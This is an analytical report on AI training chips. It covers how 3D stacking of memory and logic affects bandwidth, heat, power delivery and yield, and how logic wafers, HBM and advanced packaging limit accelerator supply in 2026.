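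If memory is short, a developer can split the model across more chips, which then have to exchange more data, or discard the activations and recalculate them during the backward pass, which takes more arithmetic. Karfakis and colleagues estimated these effects by simulating the training of Llama 3 70B on 64 A100s. When they doubled each chip's memory and chose new settings to suit, the energy per token fell by 28%. Doubling the bandwidth or the arithmetic speed saved less. Without new settings, no upgrade saved more than 6%.

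Replacing a chip's HBM with a few layers of stacked DRAM would therefore increase bandwidth but reduce capacity, which training needs more. A better design for training might keep the HBM beside the processor and use the stacked DRAM as a large, fast cache. The chip could then read weights and activations from the stack many times for each time it fetched them from HBM, saving energy on each of those reads without giving up capacity.

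Some parts of training do need more bandwidth. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) finds that HBM bandwidth limits even well-designed attention code until passages reach about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Beyond that length, arithmetic becomes the limit, because it grows with the square of the length while memory traffic grows linearly. Reinforcement learning gains more from extra bandwidth because much of it is decode, so the large speed-ups in the inference studies apply more to developers who do more of their training this way.

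## Limits of stacking, and whether it favours specialised chips or GPUs

Two stacked dies both produce heat but lose it through one shared surface. They also share one route for electric power, and a defect in either die can ruin both. Because of these problems, training chips in 2026 still keep their main memory beside the logic dies.

### Why a stack is hard to cool

In most AI accelerators a cold plate sits on top of the package and carries the heat away. Heat from the bottom die of a stack must first pass through everything above it. Silicon conducts heat well, but the layers that join dies contain solder, oxide and filler, which conduct it badly. The temperature rise across a layer is:

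temperature rise = power per unit area × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity

*Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, a simulation study from imec, describes a layer of fine solder bumps between DRAM and a GPU that is 13 micrometres thick and has a thermal conductivity of 3.6 watts per metre per degree. If an 8 cm² die sends 800 watts through that layer, the temperature rises by about 3.6°C across it. A slice of silicon four times as thick would add less than half a degree. Twelve such solder layers would add over 40°C, though hybrid bonds are thinner and add less.

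Arithmetic circuits also heat a die unevenly. A spot that produces three times the average heat can be tens of degrees hotter than its surroundings.

Memory sets the temperature limit because DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away faster when the die is hot. The chip then has to refresh the charge more often, which leaves less time for transferring data. Li, Yin and colleagues give 85°C as the usual ceiling for accelerators with stacked DRAM. *A3D-MoE* (2025), which describes a design for running mixture-of-experts models, uses JEDEC's limit of 95°C. It reports that a 12-layer memory stack traps heat in the logic die below, so the design caps the power of the whole system to keep the DRAM under the limit.

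Logic can tolerate higher temperatures than DRAM, but in a stack it can't run much hotter than the memory it touches. In the simulations for *Tasa* (2025), another stacked design for inference, the hottest point of the logic die was only three to six degrees hotter than the hottest points in the DRAM layers.

Side-by-side packaging reduces this problem but does not remove it. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) cites work in which heat from a GPU became the main cause of thermal stress in the HBM next to it.

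### Why a stack is hard to power

A 1,400-watt GPU whose circuits all ran at 0.75 volts would draw almost 1,900 amps. That current normally enters from the package below. If the designer adds a second computing die on top, the upper die's current has to pass through vias in the lower die. Doubling the current through the same vias quadruples the heat they produce.

The voltage also dips when thousands of arithmetic units start work at once. Designers therefore set the supply voltage a little higher than the circuits need, which wastes energy.

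The position of the computing die is therefore a compromise, because the bottom of the stack is close to the power supply and the top is close to the cold plate. Designers of stacked products have mostly put the computing die above the cache, which produces less heat. Stacking HBM on a GPU puts the computing die at the bottom, where it is harder to cool.

### What imec found when it put HBM on a GPU

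Imec simulated this arrangement in 2025 with four HBM stacks of 12 DRAM dies each on top of one GPU, and cooling above the memory, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). Imec based the GPU's heat map on industry power profiles. Without countermeasures, the GPU peaked at 141.7°C, while a conventional package with the HBM beside the GPU peaked at 69.1°C under the same cooling.

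The team then tried several changes:

- removing the base die from the HBM stacks
- merging neighbouring memory stacks, which spreads heat sideways
- improving the blank silicon that fills the space around the memory and conducts heat upwards
- halving the clock speed of the GPU's cores
- cooling the package from below as well as above

Together the changes brought the peak temperature down to 70.8°C. Imec gives a separate figure only for halving the clock frequency, which cut the peak from 120°C to below 100°C and made AI training steps 28% slower. The other changes must account for the rest of the drop, and much of it probably came from cooling on both sides.

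James Myers, who directs imec's system technology programme, says the stacked package still outperforms the conventional one because it does more work for its size. Imec envisages four GPUs in a package, compared with one or two in current designs. If each did about three-quarters of its normal work, the four would do as much as three GPUs at full speed, 50% more than a package with two.

But each GPU die would do a quarter less work. That would suit a company short of data-centre space but not one short of logic wafers, which is the more common complaint in 2026. In the comparison, the stacked package also has a second cold plate that the conventional one lacks.

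The 28% penalty may be too low an estimate for many training runs. If arithmetic had been the limit throughout, halving the clock would have doubled the time for each step, so the simulated job evidently spent much of its time waiting for memory or the network. Training that is limited by arithmetic would slow down more.

In the 2026 study, the same group stood the DRAM dies upright on the GPU, like books on a shelf, with slabs of silicon, copper or diamond between them to carry heat up to the cooler. This way, heat does not have to cross a dozen joints. With the same 202 gigabytes of memory, upright dies with silicon slabs reached a peak of 103.4°C, compared with 121.7°C for an improved version of the HBM-on-GPU design.

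That is still too hot for DRAM, and adding capacity makes the stack harder to cool. A 5-millimetre stack with copper slabs holds 337 gigabytes, slightly more than a Rubin GPU, and peaks at 100.2°C. With twice as much DRAM, the copper version peaks at 118.7°C. Diamond slabs lower the peak of the 337-gigabyte stack to 86.9°C, but diamond is expensive.

The imec team recommends the smallest stack because larger ones hardly improved the simulated training time. The smallest stack holds less data than a Rubin GPU can, and a model too big for it would have to be spread over more chips.

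All of these results come from simulations, and the cooling may improve. SemiAnalysis reports that at this year's ECTC, the main conference on chip packaging, TSMC and Microsoft both presented ways to run coolant through the silicon itself. The coolant would reach the heat before the joints could trap it.

### How defects multiply

Chipmakers describe the quality of a manufacturing process by its defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. If flaws fall at random, the share of dies with none is:

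yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

At an illustrative density of 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, a die of 8 cm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, has an average of 0.8 flaws, so about 45% of dies work. If the chipmaker bonds two of them without testing, both have to be good, so only about 20% of the stacks work (0.45 × 0.45).

Cutting the design into smaller dies helps only if the maker tests them before assembly. Eight untested dies of 2 cm² cover the same 16 cm² and have the same 20% chance of all being good. About 82% of the small dies work, and testing lets the maker discard only the flawed ones, so a flaw wastes 2 cm² of silicon instead of 16.

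The next table adds a 1% chance that each bond fails. The small dies form four pairs in one product, so they need four bonds.

| Method | Stacks or products that work | Silicon used per working product |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8 cm² dies, untested | 20% | 80 cm² |
| Two 8 cm² dies, tested first | 99% | 36 cm² |
| Eight 2 cm² dies, tested first | 96% | 20 cm² |

Testing large dies before bonding more than halves the silicon needed, and using small dies nearly halves it again. But the small-die design is more sensitive to bonding failures. If 5% of bonds failed instead of 1%, only 81% of its products would work.

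Makers of AI chips have good reason to bond single, tested dies instead of whole wafers, because bonding whole wafers also bonds their defective dies.

Real yields are better than the formula suggests because designers build in spare parts. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 streaming multiprocessors, and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so many flawed dies are still usable. Spares are easier to include on a GPU, with its many small processors, than on a chip with two large cores. Large systolic arrays need spare cells, or a way to bypass faulty ones, inside each array.

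Yield also falls as memory stacks get taller. If each layer joins correctly 99% of the time, a 12-layer stack succeeds 89% of the time and a 20-layer stack 82%. When the memory sits on the processor, a late failure can also waste the logic die underneath.

### How fast stacking is arriving

TechPowerUp (2024) reported that JEDEC had already agreed to raise the height limit to 775 micrometres for HBM4, from 720 for earlier generations. The higher limit lets HBM4 keep its microbumps.

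In 2026 the argument over height limits turned to the next generations of HBM. TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) relayed Korean press reports in April of a limit of about 900 micrometres, starting with HBM4E. By July, the limits under discussion for 20-layer HBM5 were as high as 1,000 micrometres, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026).

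A 20-layer stack has 21 dies, including the base. Under a height limit of 775 micrometres, each die and its joint would have about 37 micrometres. Under a limit of 1,000 micrometres, they would have about 48, slightly more than in current 16-layer HBM4 stacks. The higher limit would remove most of the pressure to switch.

The adjacent logic die still limits the height of the memory stack, because the two have to be level. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026), Jaesik Lee of SK Hynix described this limit at the Hot Chips conference in August and said that hybrid bonding wouldn't be ready for HBM4E, which delays it until HBM5 at the earliest.

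Even that date is doubtful. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that process control and cost could delay hybrid bonding past HBM5. Dishing happens when polishing hollows out the copper pads too far for them to meet. The 300°C heat is a problem because DRAM cells degrade at high temperatures.

The delay in adopting hybrid bonding leaves stacks harder to cool. Samsung claims that hybrid bonding cuts a stack's thermal resistance by more than 20%, and SK Hynix says the thermal burden on HBM has grown 2.2-fold over recent generations. Both companies are testing blocks of heat-conducting material, built into or beside the stack, as a substitute, but Lee said SK Hynix can't add its version to any generation already in design.

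Logic chips are further ahead. Intel began shipping a server processor with hybrid bonding in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But progress is slowing. TSMC's move from a 9-micrometre pitch to 6 micrometres multiplied the number of possible connections by 2.25 in two years, while the move to 4.5 micrometres, planned for 2029, will multiply it by about 1.8 in four years.

TSMC is making faster progress on which processes it can stack. It now offers 3-nanometre dies on 4-nanometre ones, according to Tom's Hardware's account of its roadmap. It expects to stack 2-nanometre on 3-nanometre within a year, 2-nanometre on 2-nanometre by 2028, and A14, the next generation, on A14 by 2029. Customers could then use TSMC's newest process in both layers, whereas today the lower die has to be a generation older.

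Customers have adopted finer stacking pitches more slowly than TSMC has introduced them. Fujitsu's Monaka will go into volume production in 2027 with a 9-micrometre pitch, although TSMC already offers 6 micrometres. Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware interprets this as caution, and contrasts it with TSMC's side-by-side packaging, where buyers rush to adopt the newest version.

### The stacked products

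Of the five products or platforms in the table, only Graphcore's Bow and AMD's MI300 are finished accelerators that customers have been able to train on.

| Product | Kind | What is stacked on what | Trains models? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore Bow | specialised | processor wafer bonded to a power-supply wafer | yes | 2022 |
| AMD MI300 | GPU | computing dies on dies with cache and connections | yes | 2023 |
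| Broadcom 3.5D | platform for custom chips | computing dies face to face on other logic or SRAM | depends on the customer | announced 2024 |
| d-Matrix Raptor | specialised | DRAM on logic | no, inference only | announced 2025 |
| Nvidia Feynman | GPU | stacked dies, layout not given | yes | planned for 2028 |

Graphcore, a British start-up, designed chips called IPUs for training and inference. Its Bow chip has almost the same processor as the previous one, bonded wafer to wafer to a second die full of capacitors. These steady the voltage by storing charge close to the circuits, so the processor could run at a higher clock speed. Graphcore claimed up to 40% more performance and 16% more work per watt.

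Bow was a sensible first use of the technique. It avoided the wafer-bonding penalty almost entirely, because little can go wrong in a die of capacitors. It also used stacking to improve power delivery, which stacking usually makes harder.

Stacking didn't save Graphcore. Each Bow chip had only 900 megabytes of fast memory and no HBM, when developers were moving to models that needed far more, and customers had to learn Graphcore's own software. The company's revenue in 2022 was $2.7 million. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for less than the roughly $700 million that investors had put in.

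AMD's MI300X reached customers at the end of 2023. It has eight small computing dies on top, next to the cooler, bonded at a 9-micrometre pitch to four larger dies that hold cache and connections. The HBM is at the side. Each computing die is a little over 1 cm², so at 0.1 defects per square centimetre almost 90% would work. AMD tests them before bonding.

*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* describes a mixture-of-experts model whose main training run used the MI300X. Still, AMD's share of new AI compute stayed small, while Nvidia led the market with GPUs that had no stacked logic. Stacking early gave AMD a competitive chip, but buyers cared more about software and supply.

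Broadcom's 3.5D platform combines 3D stacks with 2.5D packaging, and customers decide what chips to build with it. Broadcom says one package can hold up to 12 HBM stacks and more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, over seven times the area of the largest single die. The best-known product built on it, Monaka, shows that the platform works. But Monaka is a general-purpose processor, so it doesn't show how well the platform would work for an accelerator that draws more than a kilowatt.

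Raptor, from the American start-up d-Matrix, is the most radical design because it stacks the main memory itself on top of the logic. D-Matrix intends it for decode, so if it succeeds, it will be good evidence about serving models but weak evidence about training them.

Feynman will be Nvidia's first GPU with stacked dies, but Nvidia hasn't published which dies will sit on which. Putting cache under the computing dies would follow AMD's well-tried pattern, while stacking logic on logic would be much riskier at Nvidia's power levels. Broadcom and Fujitsu avoided stacking logic on logic in Monaka because of heat, and Shilov wrote that it "remains to be seen" when TSMC's customers will use it.

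### Which kind of chip gains more

Stacking may favour specialised chips because their heat is more predictable. The designers of a TPU know which parts will be hot during training and can keep them apart or place them where the cooling is best. *Tasa* does this with its cores, after its simulations showed that adding cores raises temperatures faster and less evenly in stacked chips than in flat ones.

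The measured advantage is modest, though. When imec rotated its upright memory by 90 degrees on the same GPU, more than half the chip's area became cooler, but the hottest point became 2°C hotter. Splitting the DRAM into smaller dies added 1 to 6°C, depending on the material. Changing the material of the cooling slabs shifted the peak temperature by tens of degrees. A good layout lowers the temperature by a few degrees, while stack height and cooling have a much larger effect, and GPU makers can use the same materials and coolers.

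Li, Yin and colleagues' specialised chip for serving models, which has four layers of DRAM on its logic, stays below 75°C in simulation mainly because it does little work per square millimetre. Its energy figures imply that arithmetic and memory together use only about 200 watts at full speed, on a die almost as large as an H100's. That suits decode, when memory limits the chip's speed anyway, but a training chip with so little arithmetic would need many more dies for the same job.

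Where a GPU heats up in training is also fairly predictable, because its Tensor Cores do most of the work and Nvidia knows where they are, just as Google knows where its arrays are. Nvidia must still make its stack safe for every program a customer might run, including those that heat the die in an unusual place. It can briefly lower the clock for these rare programs, which slows them somewhat without affecting the common ones.

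Control over data placement may be a better argument for specialised chips. A stacked chip reaches its rated bandwidth only if software places data carefully in the DRAM, as the VOXEL simulations showed. A company that writes its own compiler for its own models is well placed to do this. Many companies program GPUs in their own ways, so Nvidia would have to handle the placement inside its libraries, which is harder, though CUDA's engineers have solved similar problems.

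The main argument on the other side is cost. A stack needs two or more dies designed together, extra test chips and a lot of thermal work. Suppose this adds $500 million to the cost of a chip generation. That is about $170 for each of the roughly three million Blackwell packages Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, $200 for each of Amazon's 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and about $750 for each of Google's 665,000 TPU v5p chips.

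So Nvidia's volume gives it only a small advantage over Amazon, and Google's recent generations are probably produced in larger numbers than the v5p was. The extra cost is a much bigger obstacle for a company that needs 50,000 chips. Broadcom's platform reduces that obstacle because new customers can reuse packaging work that earlier ones paid for.

AMD's record also weakens the argument from volume, because experience with bonding seems to have mattered more than the number of accelerators sold. AMD sells far fewer accelerators than Google or Amazon, yet it stacked its GPUs first. It had already learned the method on ordinary processors, and sales of those processors had covered much of the cost of learning it.

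Nvidia also has influence as the largest buyer of HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix develop memory to meet its performance requirements, according to TrendForce, and slow demand from Nvidia and others for taller stacks is one reason hybrid bonding has been delayed. When memory makers design memory to stack on top of processors, they will probably put Nvidia's needs first.

Memory makers plan to sell stacked memory widely. Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM* reports that Micron is developing a vertical HBM that sits directly on AI accelerators and GPUs, with heat as a major difficulty. Samsung has a similar product at the end of its roadmap, and TSMC sells the same bonding to all its customers. Because every chipmaker can buy stacking from the same few suppliers, it is unlikely to give either specialised chips or GPUs a lasting lead in training.

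The balance is different for inference, because start-ups such as d-Matrix can accept a small memory and a cool, slow logic die, and the gains in decode are large. If stacking helps specialised chips anywhere before 2028, it will probably be in inference.

### What would settle it

The clearest test of whether stacking favours specialised chips or GPUs would compare each company's first stacked training chip with its last flat one. That would mean comparing Feynman with Rubin Ultra for Nvidia's GPUs, and the first stacked TPU or Trainium with its predecessor for specialised chips. The comparisons should use the electricity and time needed to train the same model, and allow for the newer manufacturing process, which would have improved a flat chip too.

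Three other numbers would help to explain the result. The clock speed that each chip sustains after hours of training would show whether heat is slowing it, as it did in imec's model. The temperature of the DRAM would show how much thermal margin is left for more layers. The share of finished packages that work would show whether the stack is affordable, but chipmakers rarely publish it, so buyers would have to infer it from prices and delays.

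If stacking improved a TPU or Trainium by 50% and Feynman by only 20%, designing the chip around one kind of work would have been an advantage. The opposite result would favour GPUs, as would Feynman arriving on time while the custom chips remain unstacked until 2029. On present evidence, the most likely outcome is that the gains are within 10 or 20 percentage points of each other and the chips are released about a year apart. Stacking would then increase how much training each package can do without changing who makes the package.

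## How much compute the factories can supply

Stacking can let each package do more training, but the number of packages depends on the supply of logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, which all accelerator designers buy from the same few factories.

### The scarcest input sets the total

Each accelerator needs all three inputs, so the one that runs out first limits how many accelerators the industry can make. A year's output is the smallest of these numbers:

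- logic wafers × working chips per wafer
- HBM supplied ÷ HBM per chip
- packaging wafers × working packages per wafer

The compute added that year is the number of accelerators multiplied by the compute of each one.

Suppose the factories can supply 500,000 logic wafers with 20 working chips on each, 64 million HBM stacks, and 800,000 packaging wafers with room for 15 packages each. Each chip uses eight HBM stacks and provides as much compute as five H100s. There is enough logic for 10 million chips, enough HBM for 8 million and enough packaging for 12 million. HBM therefore limits production to 8 million chips, or 40 million H100e of compute. The table shows how three changes to the design would affect this total.

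| Design | Logic allows | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Chips made | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 million | 8 million | 12 million | 8 million | 40 million H100e |
| Half the logic silicon, same speed | 20 million | 8 million | 12 million | 8 million | 40 million H100e |
| Six HBM stacks, same speed | 10 million | 10.7 million | 12 million | 10 million | 50 million H100e |
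| Same inputs, 50% faster | 10 million | 8 million | 12 million | 8 million | 60 million H100e |

Halving the logic silicon makes the chip cheaper and leaves more wafers for phones, but it adds no compute because HBM supply is still the limit. A better design adds compute only if it needs less of the scarcest input per unit of compute.

Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, may need about twice as much HBM per unit of rated compute as Rubin. Chiam and colleagues expect it to have about four times as much HBM, while its highest FP4 rating is only twice Rubin's. If so, in a year when HBM was the limit, Nvidia could supply less rated compute with Rubin Ultra than with Rubin, although the extra memory would help with very large models.

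The model treats the three inputs as fixed, but manufacturers can convert some capacity. Memory makers can switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips.

### Supply in 2026

HBM is the easiest input to estimate. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that customers wanted about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, or 4.3 billion gigabytes. That is enough for 15 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, the capacity of a Rubin or a B300. Because suppliers have sold out, they may deliver less.

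TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and outside estimates differ. Epoch AI uses 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* gives 120,000 to 140,000 for the end of 2026, based on TrendForce's tracking. If capacity grew steadily through 2026 to between 100,000 and 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package about 1.0 to 1.2 million wafers that year. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply about 15 Blackwell-size packages per wafer, or 15 to 18 million packages in total.

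Logic supply is harder to estimate because accelerators use two families of processes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 1.3 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, and SemiAnalysis's estimate is about 7% lower. Shipments appear to have increased a lot since then. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the 3-nanometre share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 28% to 33%, while the company's total revenue grew by almost 40%. Revenue from 3-nanometre wafers therefore rose by about 60%, though price increases probably account for some of that.

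I assume TSMC will produce 1.5 to 2 million N3 wafers in 2026. If 60% of them go to AI, as Chiam and colleagues forecast, AI gets 0.9 to 1.2 million. I calculated the last row of the table using their rates for converting wafers to compute, which I examine in the section on compute per wafer.

| Input | Estimated supply for AI in 2026 | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 4.3 billion gigabytes | 15 million with 288 gigabytes each |
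| CoWoS packaging | 1.0 to 1.2 million wafers | 15 to 18 million of Blackwell's size |
| N3 logic | 0.9 to 1.2 million wafers | 6 to 8 million Rubins, or 12 to 16 million Ironwoods |

The limit in the N3 row looks like the tightest, but it applies to only part of 2026's production. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins this year, and Blackwell uses the older 5-nanometre family, which has more spare capacity. N3 will matter more in 2027, when nearly all new accelerators will need it.

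The estimates for HBM and packaging are so close that errors could reverse their order. The table is therefore weak evidence of which input limits supply, though it is good evidence that no single input is far more plentiful than the others.

### Which input is scarcest now

In 2025, the main limit on AI chip production shifted from packaging to HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to about 85%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the growing scarcity of HBM to chips that carry more memory, and notes that the four companies used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025.

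Advanced logic was a less strict limit, because AI used only 10% to 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, and a chip designer who wanted more could outbid phone makers. There is less room to do this on the 3-nanometre process, N3, where phones and ordinary processors are already losing their share. Phone makers are also moving to the newer 2-nanometre process, partly because N3 capacity is so scarce.

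Reports from 2026 name all three inputs:

- In January, TSMC's managers said that their own wafers were the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.
- In March, Chiam and colleagues named N3 as the dominant limit and expected memory to be next, with packaging easing.
- In July, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.
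- In August, Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, said that capacity was "getting very close" to demand. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that he named memory and ABF substrates as the bottlenecks. (ABF is an insulating film used in the layer that connects a package to its circuit board.)
- In September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported shortages of both the newest processes and packaging.

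Memory is probably the scarcest input at the end of 2026. Prices are better evidence of scarcity than executives' statements, and memory prices have risen the most. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes much smaller increases at TSMC, of up to 20% for packaging and 5% to 10% for advanced wafers. Epoch AI expects HBM to remain in short supply through 2027, and says customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

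A 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices such as phones and laptops would free enough wafers to make only 20% to 27% of the HBM needed in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that the freed DRAM would equal nearly 80% of that demand in bits, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and HBM4 takes nearly four times as much. They expect a smaller fall in shipments, of 10% to 15%.

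Memory makers also now have less reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM was once much more profitable, but the shortage has raised margins on ordinary DRAM to about the same level or higher. Chiam and colleagues expect buyers to have to pay more for HBM in 2027 contracts.

Packaging could become the limit again. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper did, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC plans one for 2028 with the area of 14 full-size dies, which would hold about 10 computing dies and 20 HBM stacks. Fewer than six would fit on a wafer, compared with about 15 Blackwell packages, so doubling the number of packaging wafers won't double the number of packages.

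### When the factories will expand

N3 capacity will grow in steps. TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for N3. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call, the new factories should start volume production on these dates:

| Location | Start of N3 production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
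| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

A new factory takes time to reach full output, so most of the extra wafers will arrive in 2028. Wei also expects capacity for the 2-nanometre family to more than double in 2027. This will help AI indirectly at first, by moving phone chips off N3.

TSMC has raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, still doesn't plan to build everything that customers ask for. He said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts added together were "not a truth". TSMC sends its own staff to check that American data centres will be ready for the chips.

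Packaging should grow faster. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates that CoWoS capacity will more than double, from over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* gives a rise of about half over the same period, from 130,000 to 200,000, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) projects 260,000 by 2028. Even so, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will begin to ease only slightly by 2027.

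These dates fit Chiam and colleagues' forecast that TSMC won't meet demand before 2028. They don't fully support Huang's view that a bottleneck in chipmaking lasts two or three years at most. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce, even though TSMC has nearly doubled its capacity each year.

### Compute per wafer

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 (about 109,000) would make either 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s (Ironwoods). That is about 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 Ironwoods per wafer. The next table compares the two sets of chips, first by their ratings and then by their MLPerf results on DeepSeek-V3.

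| Measure | 0.7 million Rubins | 1.5 million Ironwoods | Rubins ÷ Ironwoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, million petaFLOP/s | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| FP8, million petaFLOP/s | 12.3 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 4-bit training format, million petaFLOP/s | 24.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| MLPerf training speed, in millions of Ironwoods | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Ironwood's BF16 figure is an estimate based on half its FP8 speed, the usual ratio for a TPU. Rubin's lead is largest in FP4 because Ironwood runs FP4 no faster than FP8.

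The MLPerf row is the best guide to training. It shows Rubin ahead by only about 13% per wafer, which is within the error of the estimate. Rounding alone could put the true lead anywhere from 2% to 26%.

The conversion is a bigger source of doubt. On Epoch AI's assumptions about the B200's dies, a wafer would yield about 19 Rubins, three times Chiam and colleagues' figure. One possible reason is that they count the other N3 chips in a Rubin system, including its host processors, network switches and optical parts. If their TPU figure doesn't count such chips, the comparison is unfair to Rubin. The comparison also uses Ironwood, Google's previous generation of TPU. TPU 8t is about 35% faster in FP8 and would come out slightly ahead of Rubin if Google gets as many from each wafer.

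The result is similar for memory. The Rubins would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, and the Ironwoods, at 192 gigabytes each, about 290 million. But Rubin's HBM4 takes more wafer area per bit than Ironwood's older HBM, so the Ironwoods would use only about 7% more DRAM wafer area. They would also do 12% less training, so Rubin does about 20% more training per DRAM wafer.

On these figures, moving wafers from GPUs to specialised chips, or back, changes the total supply of training compute by perhaps 10% or 20%, which is less than the effect of a single year of TSMC's expansion.

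### What specialised chips add to the total

Cheaper chips would let buyers get more compute if money were the limit, but when supply is the limit, specialised chips can raise the total only if they are made with production capacity that GPUs wouldn't have used.

Money from Google, Amazon and their customers encourages factories to expand, but building new capacity takes years, so in the short run the extra money mostly raises prices. Tom's Hardware reports that customers who want more than their allocation may pay up to 25% more. Chen reports that Amazon's chip division has recently gained N3 capacity at TSMC, but this came from the same limited supply. According to a report carried by NDTV, Nvidia is also providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS packaging at SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company.

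Specialised chips have done most to widen the supply in packaging. Intel's EMIB joins dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a layer of silicon under the whole package. Chiam and colleagues say that Trainium and TPU have adopted it to some degree. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Intel is preparing to scale up a newer version, EMIB-T, for customers' 2027 products. Wei, TSMC's CEO, welcomed the competition because each package that Intel assembles lets TSMC sell more wafers. He also hinted in October that TSMC would help customers if Intel fell short.

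EMIB adds compute only when packaging is the limit. In the worked example, it would have added nothing, because there was enough packaging for 12 million chips but enough HBM for only 8 million. It will be most valuable if memory supply grows faster than expected in 2027. Other packaging lines will take longer. Broadcom and the Taiwanese company Powertech plan a $400 million joint venture in Singapore that could start production in 2028. GlobalFoundries will make interposers for TSMC's CoWoS, mostly from 2028.

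Other foundries can't add much soon either. TrendForce says that designers finalise most chips one to three years in advance, and that Samsung and Intel are still behind TSMC at 3 nanometres. Wei says it takes about five years to adopt a new technology and bring a product to high volume, and that changing foundry isn't easy. TSMC is in talks to use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, but insists on running it.

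Specialised inference chips might help training indirectly. SRAM chips such as Trainium3SR use no HBM, so if they took over much of the decode work, more HBM would be left for training chips. Nvidia's LPU would have the same effect, so this advantage isn't limited to custom designs.

### What stacking does to supply

In the worked example, logic was plentiful and HBM was the limit. A designer could add compute without using more HBM by stacking an extra computing die on each chip, provided the models could run well with less memory bandwidth per operation. But a stacked chip uses more logic wafers, so stacking would lower the number of chips the factories could make in a year when N3 wafers were the limit.

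3D stacking also needs a fourth input, TSMC's SoIC bonding lines. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra and Feynman Reportedly to Boost TSMC SoIC* (2026) cites supply chain sources who say TSMC plans SoIC capacity of 10,000 to 15,000 wafers a month by 2026. There are also estimates of 30,000 to 40,000, but the source of the lower range is clearer. The lower range is about a tenth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

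With two large dies per accelerator and a 60% yield, each bonding wafer would provide the lower dies for 19 accelerators. At that rate, 10,000 to 15,000 wafers a month would be enough for 2.3 to 3.4 million stacked accelerators a year if AI chips got all the capacity. But AMD and Apple also use these lines, and Broadcom needs them for its customers' chips.

Stacking 10 million accelerators a year would take about 44,000 wafers a month, roughly 30,000 more than TSMC planned for 2026. TrendForce reports that every 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity costs $6.8 billion to $7.0 billion, so the expansion would cost about $20 billion. TSMC has budgeted between $6 billion and $13 billion for packaging, testing, mask making and similar items in 2026. TSMC could expand that much by 2029 or 2030, but by 2028 Nvidia will probably have to share a much smaller supply with the makers of specialised chips.

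### How fast total compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of that work, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The true rate was probably a little lower than 3.3, because gaps in the early data make the starting total too small.

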